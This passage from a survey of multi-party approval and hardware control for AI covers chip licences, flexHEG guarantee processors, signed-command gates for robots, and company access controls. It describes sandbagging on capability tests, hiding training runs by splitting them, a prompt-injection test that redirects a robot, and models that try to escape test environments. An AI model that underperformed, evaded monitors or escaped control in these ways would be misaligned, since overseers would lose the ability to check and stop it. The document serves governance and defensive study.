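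Petrie leaves open who should sign, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement. To guard against theft, Petrie recommends that a quorum of independent parties control the signing key. Petrie leaves licences that themselves require the consent of several parties for future work. The public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it on an existing chip when the membership changes. Approvers who hold shares of a single signing key could issue fresh shares to new members, but former members who kept enough of the old shares could still sign together.

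There would also be too many licences for people to approve each one. Every block needs its own licence, so a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. Software would have to sign them automatically. The approvers would decide which owners or data centres qualify, and would step in only to change that list.

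A security block can verify the signature and count operations, but it can't detect whether the chip is training a model or answering questions, or which model it is running. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or approved workloads only as a possible extension.

If one approver doesn't respond under a three-of-five rule, the other four can still sign licences. Under a five-of-five rule, the chips keep working until their allowances run out, and any chip that restarts in the meantime stays off. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. If the signing key is lost, every chip that depends on it stops permanently. Petrie therefore advises keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

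The embedded off-switch has so far only been designed, and Ansari classes it as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, billion-dollar private project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a government that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal, because that government may have helped to design or manufacture them.

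### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose flexHEG, a system that can take account of what an AI chip is computing. A small second processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip, encrypt and sign data, and block operations that break its rules. Its design would be public so that rival governments could inspect it for hidden functions.

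A sealed enclosure contains both processors and the chip's memory. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure wipes all secrets, including the key the device uses to sign its statements. It can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it. The proposal keeps this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A hostile government might be able to stop another country's chips, but it could not destroy them remotely.

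Petrie and colleagues call the enclosure tamper-proof, a word that specialists in such devices avoid. Petrie and Aarne found four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM device. These products protect small processors that hold keys, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough if inspectors only need to know how a chip has been used. To enforce a rule about future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip when someone tampers with it, because otherwise the owner could break in openly and keep using the chip.

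The guarantee processors attach signed receipts to intermediate results so that others can check how much computing went into a model. If three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to a training run, the receipts add up to 9 × 10²⁴, and the devices can issue a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The devices can also record which data the developer used. A device can show roughly where it is by how quickly it exchanges messages with a trusted computer at a known location, since no signal travels faster than light.

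Either the owner alone or a quorum of states could control the rules on a flexHEG device. With a quorum, the guarantee processor accepts a new rule only if enough of the named parties have signed it. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update require different approvers, and let an update change the conditions for later updates. A majority could then use one update to remove a dissenting member from the quorum.

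David "davidad" Dalrymple, who had the original idea for flexHEG, wanted permanent limits on future rules, such as one preventing any later update from forcing a device to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider such limits unlikely to work in early versions. Engineers would have to formally define what counts as reporting or as a backdoor, and enforce that definition with firmware that nobody could ever correct.

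Failing to sign an update to the rules has wider consequences than failing to sign a single licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. Approvers who couldn't agree on new rules would then have to re-sign the old ones to keep the chips running. To soften this, they propose a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. Under it, a device whose licence or rules have expired could still work in a small cluster or run programs that the authorities had already signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards.

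The baseline reduces the damage an approver can do by not responding, but mistakes in it would be hard to fix because nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction. A model signed as safe might also turn out to be dangerous after its approval could no longer be revoked. Petrie and colleagues add that most chips that only run models could operate permanently on the baseline, while developers applied for licences to do more general work. People would then get most of their AI answers from unlicensed chips.

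The only flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption in detail. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into all leading accelerators, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work. If manufacturers started in October 2026, the older chips would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, which leaves only quicker methods, such as replacing the network card in existing servers with one that acts as the guarantee processor. Such added hardware is easier to detach than a circuit inside the chip. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow a chip to pass all its data through the processor.

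### Several governments signing for one training run

Large training runs are rare, expensive and easy to identify, so they suit approval by several parties better than most other uses of AI chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG devices could require several states to approve a large new run. The states would first agree on a threshold, measured in arithmetic operations. A developer who wanted to exceed it would describe the planned run to them, and each state that approved would sign a licence. Without enough signatures, the guarantee processors would block any operation that took the model's total over the threshold.

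Ansari compares this to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. But the two people in a missile silo serve the same government and follow the same written procedure, while governments that sign for a training run may be rivals and have to decide before anyone can test the model. A licence could cover the run in stages, with automatic tests of the model's abilities along the way. Petrie and colleagues propose such tests, but warn that a developer might train the model to do badly on them and that detecting this is a very difficult open problem.

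The devices can verify the size of a run better than its purpose, but a developer could disguise even the size by splitting the run into smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. FlexHEG receipts would reveal the total if the developer combined the pieces on flexHEG devices, but not if it combined them on ordinary chips. A developer could also keep the pieces as separate networks and send each question to the one that handled it best. Petrie and colleagues think that moving weights to ordinary chips is unlikely to gain a developer more than another tenfold increase in computing would, so states could compensate by lowering the threshold.

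No prototype of multi-party control existed when Ansari's review appeared in April 2026. Ansari rates the idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and lists four unsettled questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a government fails to respond, who should choose the signatories, and how much delay the process would add. The delay is probably the least serious of these, because a run that lasts for months can wait a few days for a signature.

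A missing response is harder to deal with. If silence counts as refusal and every signature is required, any government can stop a run without giving a reason. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, a developer could win approval by preventing the request from arriving. A chip can check whether a signature is present, but not whether a government that hasn't signed is unwilling, undecided or cut off. Someone else would have to certify that the request had arrived and the deadline had passed, and that party would become an approver too. Requiring only a majority of signatures avoids the problem when one government is silent, but it also removes each government's veto.

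The governments also have to decide how long a signature lasts. If they sign once at the beginning, they can't stop the run when something goes wrong. If the developer needs a new licence every week, the governments can stop the run by refusing to renew, but they can also demand something in return for each renewal. Neither flexHEG report settles this choice.

### Licences for running a model

Most of these proposals concern training, although a developer can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion review from September, examines 20 mechanisms that apply to running models. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, including access controls that decide which customers may use a model, filters that check its output, and procedures for suspending an account or withdrawing a model. The ratings are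 mostly Ansari's own judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

The September review pairs these mechanisms with the hardware proposals from April. It matches suspending a deployed model with the embedded off-switch, and limiting a customer's rate of use with slowing a chip down remotely. None of the 20 mechanisms corresponds to multi-party control of training runs. Under the access controls that Ansari documents, the company that provides the model can grant or withdraw permission by itself. Output filtering, the mechanism closest to a release gate for answers, has no hardware counterpart.

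Ansari does link flexHEG to certificates for individual outputs. Such a certificate would show which model produced an answer, from which input and on what protected hardware, but it wouldn't hold the answer back. Ansari rates these certificates as needing more research, a rating that the September review equates with roughly five to ten years. The research system described earlier, in which an enclave links each answer to hashes of the model and its inputs, already does much of what a certificate would do, but no major provider offers it.

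Ansari judges none of the 20 mechanisms in the review adequate against a state that runs a model on its own machines, and judges 17 of them inadequate. Such a state can leave out the company's filters, account checks and usage limits. Chip licensing still works if the state depends on licensed chips, because the embedded off-switch stops those chips whatever they are computing. It does not affect chips sold before the mechanism existed, and Petrie and colleagues accept that some people will always have access to unlicensed hardware.

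### A licence cannot judge an answer

A licence can limit who computes and how much, but it doesn't determine which answers may be released, because a safe answer and a dangerous one can require the same operations on the same chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The device can't detect whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

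They reply that programmable rules can require safeguards as well as limit quantities. A device could be programmed to run a powerful model only if a specified filter was also running, and to block the transfer of the model's weights to any chip without the same rule. They call this controlled deployment. Ansari finds that an operator with its own machines can switch off today's output filters, and that anyone who can retrain the model can teach it to avoid them. On a flexHEG device the operator could do neither, provided no copy of the weights had already leaked.

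Controlled deployment therefore makes a filter hard to remove but does not make it better at recognizing a dangerous answer, and the same is true of a checking program in an enclave. The guarantee processor is also too small to judge answers itself. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. A filter that is a large model would have to run on the AI chip, with the guarantee processor checking samples of its work. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends partly on the hope that researchers will learn to define in technical terms which uses are acceptable.

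The same hardware could also gate individual answers. The guarantee processor handles everything that leaves the chip and can encrypt it, so it could hold each answer until a quorum had signed for it. Petrie and colleagues mention approval of specific actions, but their example is a training run. Gating answers would prevent the operator from skipping the approvers, but the approvers would still have to read each answer, so it would suit only a few important outputs.

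### The veto as a means of coercion

Whoever can withhold a licence can threaten to shut down another country's hospitals, banks or laboratories if those institutions depend on licensed chips. Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would give a few chip-producing countries, chiefly the United States, leverage that many others would find unacceptable. Ansari also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate to which supporters often compare their plans, works with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

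Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system of this kind could be abused. Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, which makes it harder for one state to impose rules that serve its own interests. But if all five members of a group have to sign each licence, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by not signing.

Ansari mentions proposals that would instead require several jurisdictions to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but says nobody has designed them in detail. If chips stop working unless they are licensed, a single signature rule can't make them both hard to switch off and hard to use for dangerous work. Suppose five governments want a shutdown to require agreement from at least four of them. Any two must then be able to keep the chips running, so a licence can need no more than two signatures. The same two governments could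 then license a training run that the other three considered reckless. Separate rules for ordinary computing and very large runs would help, if the chips could reliably tell the two apart.

Petrie and colleagues point out that a country with its own chip factories could gradually leave the system by making chips without the mechanism. A country that imports all its chips could not, so the system would bind importers more tightly even if it formally treated all members as equals.

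Petrie and colleagues also describe two arrangements with less room for coercion. In the first, a binding commitment, owners choose to place their own chips under a rule for a fixed period and can prove to others that they have done so. Two rivals could each commit on condition that the other does the same, and renew before the period ends. In the second, the devices could produce evidence about how their owners use them without blocking any use. This second arrangement gives no government a new power to switch off another's chips. However, a state that breaks the agreement can still carry out its training run, and the others can respond only after the evidence shows a violation or stops arriving.

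## Equipment that obeys only signed commands

A chip licence controls computing before anyone knows what the computing will produce. Designers can also restrict the equipment that would carry out the model's requests. The model can then run on any machine and write anything, but a robot, a valve or a laboratory instrument acts only on commands that approved people or programs have authorized.

The model runs at full speed under this arrangement because nobody has to encrypt its computation. The equipment also rejects unsigned commands from models its owner has never heard of, and a stolen copy running on a thief's computer needs the same approvals as the original. But the signature check applies only to actions, so it doesn't stop anyone from reading the model's answers.

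### A module that checks every command

In one design for self-driving cars, a small program called the rule-enforcement module sits between the AI and the steering, brakes and motor. The AI runs on a separate computer with no direct connection to any of them. The module checks each command from the AI against human-written rules, taking into account the state of the car, such as its speed. It passes on commands that comply and corrects or rejects the rest. For example, one rule sets the largest steering angle allowed at each speed. If a command exceeds that angle, the module reduces it to the limit.

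The approvers sign the rules, not the individual commands. An official at a road traffic authority, for example, plugs a USB key into a signing computer that has no network connection. A chip in the USB key holds the private key and signs a hash of the rules. The module checks this signature before loading the rules, and a security chip in the car checks the signatures on the module and the operating system before they start. The designers also allow a quorum, so a new set of rules could require signatures from a majority of a parliament.

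A committee can study each version of the rules because they change rarely, but it could never study steering commands, which arrive many times a second. Like the people who approve the checking program in Christiano's encrypted box, the committee never sees the individual cases the rules govern.

Commands from the module to the steering carry no signature. Instead, the operating system lets only the module use the port that leads to the steering and brakes. In a demonstration, Linux blocked a hostile program that tried to open the port. However, the demonstration code identifies the port by its file name, so a program with administrator rights on that computer could create a second name for the same device and bypass the check. If the steering unit verified signatures that people had made elsewhere, breaking into the computer in between would not be enough to control the steering.

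The designers tested the module with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, by having it plan routes across square grids with blocked cells. On its own, the model succeeded in 90% of runs on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 grids and 10% on 7×7 grids. When the module rejected each illegal move and asked it to try again, the model succeeded every time. This is good evidence that rejections and retries correct mistakes, but weak evidence about a hostile AI, since GPT-4o-mini was not trying to defeat the module and few rules are as simple as staying on the road.

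### What the proof depends on

The designers also offer a formal proof that every command reaching the equipment is acceptable. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. There is a set of rules *q* that makes any command acceptable in any situation. For every command *c* and every state *s*, correct(*c*, *q*, *s*) is one of the commands acceptable in state *s*.
2. Nobody can forge a signature, and no two files have the same hash. The module that starts is therefore the one its developer signed, and the rules it loads are *q*.
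3. The module applies the rules exactly as written.
4. Every command that leaves the module is therefore acceptable.

Step 2 contains the cryptography and makes assumptions that engineers already rely on for software updates and banking. But the proof depends mostly on step 1, which assumes that people can write rules that turn any command into a safe one in every situation. That is most of what anyone would want the proof to establish. The designers acknowledge this assumption and leave the quality of the rules to governments and experts. Even if perfect rules exist, the authority may not have found them, and its signatures would protect rules with a gap from tampering just as well as perfect ones.

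The design suits equipment that has a safe resting state and a short list of permitted jobs. A laboratory instrument can usually sit idle without harm, so its rules can reject anything they do not explicitly allow. Rejecting every doubtful command can be dangerous in a car, because the module treats a rejected command as an instruction to do nothing, even if the car is heading for a wall.

Step 3 is more plausible, because the module is simple. Its rules allow no randomness or recursion, so engineers can test it exhaustively or verify it mathematically. But the module decides based only on the current command and state, so it can enforce a weekly limit only if another component keeps the running total and supplies it as part of the state.

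The proof also assumes that the AI can attack only through software. It does not cover an AI that persuades a technician to rewire the steering, or a thief who has the USB key and can use it.

### Tying an approval to one action

A command can satisfy every safety rule without being authorized. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that has to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the robot's route then redirects it to Station 103. A safety check accepts the new route because it involves no collision or excessive speed, but the operator never authorized delivery to Station 103.

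In one design, the operator signs a mission, a structured record of the robot, the permitted actions, the objects and places involved, any numerical limits and an expiry time. A gate in front of the robot's controller compares every proposed action with this record. Text from a camera, a web page or the language model can affect the plan, but only a new signature can change the mission. A second gate checks physical safety, and the robot moves only if both gates accept the action.

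Riskier actions need more approvals. The gate gives each action a risk score based on factors such as location, force and effect on privacy. Moving along a public corridor might need only the operator's signature, while entering a restricted area might also need a supervisor's. Handling hazardous material or disabling a safety interlock could require signatures from *t* of *n* approvers. The language model can't lower the score by describing an action more mildly, because the gate translates each action into a standard form before scoring it.

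Each high-risk approval is a signature on a hash of the mission's identifier, the exact action, a summary of the robot's situation, an expiry time and a counter. Chepuri and Srivastava also want each approval to apply to only one robot and one version of the mission. An approval to enter one storeroom doesn't let the robot into the next one, and nobody can reuse it the next day or transfer it to a stronger robot.

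If the approvers sign separately, checking *r* approvals takes about *r* times as long as checking one. Chepuri and Srivastava report no timings, but their prototype uses Ed25519 signatures, which an ordinary processor can verify in well under a millisecond. They say that waiting for supervisors may take longer than the cryptography, and it almost certainly will whenever a person has to read something before signing.

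The gate blocks ordinary actions if the clock, the network or any check fails. A robot that freezes while holding something heavy could be a hazard, so the operator can authorize a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or releasing dangerous force.

To test the gate, Chepuri and Srivastava planted false instructions in the information they gave two language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. They also wrote eleven attacks by hand, choosing actions that were physically safe but unauthorized. The safety check alone accepted all eleven, but with the authorization gate added, the system rejected them all and still accepted seven legitimate actions.

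These results support keeping authority outside the language model, since the two models differed widely in how easily they were fooled and the gate worked equally well with both. They provide much less evidence about quorums, because only one of the eleven handmade attacks tried to get around the requirement for several approvals. The tests also did not involve a real robot or a full simulation.

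One early trial also went wrong when the gate accepted an unwanted return to base. The operator was supposed to let the robot return only when its battery was low, but the mission record left out that condition. After Chepuri and Srivastava added it, the gate rejected the same action. As with the rules for the car, the signature guaranteed that nobody had changed the record but not that the record was complete.

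### Signing a decision to restart an agent

Several people can also sign a decision about whether an AI system may continue running. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) considers an AI agent that has stopped because its monitoring software detected a lasting change in its behaviour. The agent may not restart itself, so a person reviews the evidence and decides whether to resume it, refuse, or recalibrate the baseline against which the software measures its behaviour.

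The result is an Accountability Proof Block, which contains the system's evidence, the person's decision and reasons, and a signature that covers both. The system can't forge a decision because it doesn't have the person's key, and the person can't later claim to have seen different evidence. In the *k*-of-*n* version, at least *k* different people sign the same evidence and decision.

Fernandez tested this version on 7,000 events. The software accepted every decision with enough genuine signatures and rejected every decision that had too few, included a forged signature, or counted the same person twice. Fernandez also submitted one signed decision 1,000 times within the five minutes it was valid. The software accepted all 1,000 copies when it kept no list of the decisions it had already accepted, but only the first when it kept one.

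Fernandez describes the block as a tool for accountability, not access control. Anyone with a valid key can sign a harmful decision, and the block then proves whose key signed it. Requiring *k* signatures prevents some harm, because a thief with one key can no longer restart the agent if its software refuses to run without a valid block. But *k* approvers can still agree on a bad decision, and although attribution may deter them, it can't undo a release.

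A signature also doesn't prove that a person thought about the decision. In a simulation of the whole process, 1,800 halts needed a signed decision. A program made each decision by comparing a score with fixed thresholds, and the software signed it in the name of a single registered person. Under the default settings, the program resumed the agent every time. That was a reasonable way to test the software, but a real organization could automate its approvals the same way and produce equally valid records.

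### Separate signatures, a joint signature or a master key

Equipment can check each approver's signature separately, or the approvers can use their key shares to produce one joint signature, called a threshold signature. A third option is for a hardware security module (HSM) to count the approvals and sign the command with a master key. The choice affects what the equipment has to store and what a thief has to steal.

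| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature | HSM with a master key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in the equipment | All approvers' public keys and the quorum rule | One public key | One public key |
| Signatures to check | *k* | One | One |
| Evidence of who approved | The signatures themselves | Usually none in the signature | The HSM's own records |
| What a thief needs | *k* approvers' keys | *k* key shares | *k* approvers' keys, or control of the HSM |
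| To replace an approver | Update every machine | Issue new shares | Update the HSM |

Separate signatures are probably the best choice for a laboratory with a few machines. They show who approved each command, and the approvers never have to run a protocol together. Porechna points out that approvers can keep their keys in ordinary HSMs, which can produce a standard signature but not a share of a threshold signature. But a stolen key remains useful until someone updates every machine to reject it. With threshold signatures, approvers can make a stolen share worthless by replacing their shares, without changing the equipment.

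An HSM with a master key is convenient for equipment that can check only one signature, but it is a single point of failure. If the HSM breaks or its owner switches it off, nobody can authorize anything. An attacker who takes it over needs no approvals, as is also true at cryptocurrency firms that use this arrangement.

The choice also affects how easily the owner can change to a new type of signature. A large enough quantum computer could forge most signatures in use today, including the Ed25519 signatures that Chepuri, Srivastava and Fernandez all use. According to Porechna, a US executive order of June 2026 requires the federal government's most important systems to switch to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. Laboratory and industrial machines bought now may still be in use then.

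With separate signatures, approvers can register a new type of key at different times, as long as the equipment can run the new verification method. During the change, a quorum that includes an old key still has the weakness of the old type. Porechna, whose scheme competes with threshold signatures, says that quantum-resistant threshold signatures are mostly still at the research stage. One approved family of quantum-resistant signatures relies only on hash functions, and a threshold version would require the approvers to compute the hash function jointly, which would be too demanding to be practical.

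### Computing in one country and permission in another

*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* proposes a gate in front of every model output, including text. It is a contributor's post on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion forum, and is not Commission policy. The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to invited partners. The contributor objects that this restriction is a company policy that no technical mechanism enforces.

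The proposal divides an AI system into a compute plane and an authority plane. The compute plane runs the model and can be in any country, even on machines that nobody fully trusts. The authority plane holds the keys needed for release and stays under the control of a body such as a European regulator. Before releasing an output, the authority plane checks a temporary identity showing that someone authorized the request, a token stating the request's permitted purpose and jurisdiction, and a "fingerprint" of how the model behaved during the run. The contributor says this would give regulators a veto over "every single token" the model generates.

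Separating the compute plane from the authority plane makes sense for actions. A European power station could ignore any command without a European signature, wherever the model was running. But the separation leaves a large gap for text, because a hostile operator could read the model's answer in the compute plane and ignore the authority plane. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a similar post on the forum, assumes that the computing infrastructure may be hostile. Keeping the answer from such an operator would require encrypted execution, computation on shares or an enclave.

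The fingerprint has a similar problem, because it describes a run on machines that the regulator doesn't control. Without attestation or other independent evidence, the operator could report a fingerprint from an approved run while doing something else. The contributor also criticizes output filters for acting only after the model generates a dangerous answer, but the proposed gate acts at the same point. Its advantage over an ordinary filter is that someone other than the AI company holds the release keys.

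### An order to a DNA synthesizer

Suppose that a laboratory uses an AI to design pieces of DNA and order them from its own synthesizer, a machine that builds DNA from a sequence of letters. The laboratory wants two of three people to approve each order: the project leader, a biosafety officer and a reviewer from another institution. The synthesizer stores their three public keys. An order then goes through these steps:

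1. The AI proposes a sequence and a quantity.
2. Ordinary software puts the order into a fixed format and adds the synthesizer's serial number, the project's current version number, an expiry time and an order number that nobody has used before.
3. Each approver opens the order on a separate device that the AI can't control, screens the sequence and, if satisfied, signs a hash of the whole order.
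4. The synthesizer computes the hash of the order it has received and looks for valid signatures from two different approvers.
5. It also checks the serial number, the project version, the expiry time and the order number.
6. If everything is correct, it records the order number as used and starts work.

If the AI changes one letter of the sequence after the approvers have signed, the synthesizer rejects the order. It counts each approver only once, even if they sign twice. It also records the order number before it starts, so nobody can get a second batch by cutting the power halfway through and sending the order again.

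A two-of-three rule balances the risk of delay against the risk of theft. The table compares three rules, assuming that each approver is available on 90% of days and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, all independently.

| Approvals required | Days on which an order can go ahead | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 90% | 1% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
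| Three of three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three approvers is better than relying on a single approver on both counts. The advantage disappears if the chances are not independent, for example if all three approvers keep their keys in the same office.

The approvers still have to understand what they are signing. A long string of letters means little to a person, so approvers would depend on screening software, and one who signs without checking the result adds no protection. They could also approve several harmless-looking orders that someone later joins into a dangerous sequence. To catch this, they would have to compare each new order with the laboratory's earlier ones, and they would still miss pieces ordered elsewhere.

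The signatures also control only this synthesizer. If the AI displays the sequence on a screen, anyone in the room can copy it without approval, because the unsigned text includes the full sequence and lacks only the signatures the machine requires. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to encrypt the AI's answer until the approvers released it.

Someone with a copy could then use a machine that doesn't check signatures, such as an older synthesizer or one at another laboratory. The owner of the laboratory's own machine could also bypass the check by adding a fourth public key, reinstalling software from before the check existed, or connecting a different controller directly to the pumps and valves. A manufacturer can make this harder by sealing the controller and requiring its own signature on every software update, but anyone with the manufacturer's key could then sign an update that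 bypasses the three approvers.

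## Approval rules and outbound limits in use at AI companies

AI companies already use some of the parts these designs need. Anthropic requires a second person's approval before an employee can access a model's weights, limits how fast data can leave its computers, and uses programs to check what its models write. It described all three measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections are for models that might help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it had not established whether Opus 4 was such a model.

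### Two people for access to the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party rule, enforced by software, for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval at the time of the request from a second person, who can judge that reason. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

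Anthropic claims only that the two-party rule makes an attacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. ASL-3 does not cover threats from "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone who can make a request under the rule. The second approval still hinders a dishonest employee, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop one.

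By February 2026 the two-party rule also covered other sensitive resources, according to Anthropic's Risk Report of that month, which specifies that the approver is a second employee. Anthropic redacted part of the rule's description. The report lists nine other controls. For example, privileged accounts require a new login every hour, and requests from unapproved network locations fail even with valid credentials. The August 2026 edition again lists ten controls, with caveats on six of them redacted, according to the blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and readers cannot tell which six.

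Some accounts have standing access, which means they don't need approval for each use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Some presumably remain, since a server that loads a model at night can't wait for two people to approve it.

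Anyone who can change the access software can also remove its approval rules. In 2025 Anthropic therefore required additional reviews for some changes to code that protects the weights, and a cryptographic signature on every change. The signature identifies who made the change, not who approved it. The company also used Claude to help review routine changes. It listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work.

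### Limiting how fast data can leave

An outbound bandwidth limit, or egress control, works at the boundary of a secure computing environment. Equipment there measures the data going out and holds back anything above a set rate. Suppose that a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and that the limit is 1 megabyte, or 10⁶ bytes, per second. Copying the weights out then takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

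The limit gives the company time to notice unusual traffic and block it, though it doesn't prevent theft of the weights by itself. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", and transferring 3 terabytes under the limit would take almost five weeks.

A thief can shorten the delay by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4. This makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the file to a quarter of its size, so copying it out takes 2.9 days. The limit has to apply to the whole environment, because if ten machines each have their own limit of 1 megabyte per second, the full terabyte can leave through them in 28 hours. The limit also has to be high enough for ordinary work. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 10,000 users, at about four bytes per token, needs 2 megabytes per second for its answers alone.

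Bandwidth limits protect weights because weights are large, but an output can be dangerous at any size. A dangerous paragraph of 1,000 characters takes up about a kilobyte, so it leaves in a thousandth of a second under the same limit. To delay it by an hour, the company would have to lower the limit to about a quarter of a byte per second, which would make the model unusable for customers.

Anthropic announced its outbound limits in May 2025 and called them preliminary. It expected eventually to set them so low that an intruder could hardly steal the model weights undetected, even after breaking into much of its network. By August 2026 it had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The default block lets Anthropic control where data can go as well as how fast, but any permitted connection can still carry a paragraph of model output.

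The next step would be an air gap, meaning a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals. By October, it had run work in prototype isolated environments, mostly without the physical security that real ones would need, to measure how much they would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

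### Programs that approve answers and actions

Anthropic screens individual answers with classifiers, which are language models trained to recognize prohibited content. The company wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then generated example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers check a customer's request and the model's answer in real time, and can block the answer. In May 2025 they covered only biological weapons.

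Even within that subject, Anthropic did not aim to stop every dangerous answer. Its advisers thought a model would help a weapon-maker mainly through repeated exchanges over a long period, so the classifiers target methods of getting such help consistently. Anthropic did not intend them to block single, widely available facts, although they often do. More powerful programs examine conversations afterwards, but they cannot retract an answer that has already been sent.

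After the incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test attacked real computer systems, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the requested action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is the only approver in this release gate, and no person is alerted when it wrongly allows an action.

Anthropic can switch these classifiers off, and it deliberately exempts some customers after its staff review their legitimacy, compliance with the rules and information security. It has also switched classifiers off without realizing the consequences. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is, about 50,000 people had this access,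 and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

### One model with several levels of access

Developers also stage releases by giving a capability to a few customers before, or instead of, everyone else. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model, according to Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation and runs without the cyber safeguards. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, follow the same arrangement. According to their system card, they have the strongest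 cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released, and Fable 5.1 keeps Fable 5's biological safeguards.

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so only classifiers and account permissions on the servers keep a Fable customer from using the abilities of Mythos. Shevlane calls this a use control. It works only as long as the weights stay with companies that apply it and access credentials stay secret. In April 2026 contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to steal a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, for about two weeks, as rud.is recounts. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out.

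OpenAI has staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In August 2026 it was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to another Axios report from that month, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version for general customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

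In both cases the developer chooses the customers and runs the software that enforces the choice. It can also decide not to release a model. Anthropic's August report mentions a stronger internal model, "Model 2", which the company had no plans to offer to outsiders.

### Who outside the company can stop a release

Governments can legally order a company to suspend access to its models. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could get around the safeguards.

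In late June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June the company announced the end of the controls. For a few days, the government decided who could use a model, much as an outside approver would. But it had no key or switch of its own, so it relied on Anthropic's staff to carry out the order. A company willing to break the law could have left the models running. A chip licence would let approvers stop the computing without the operator's help.

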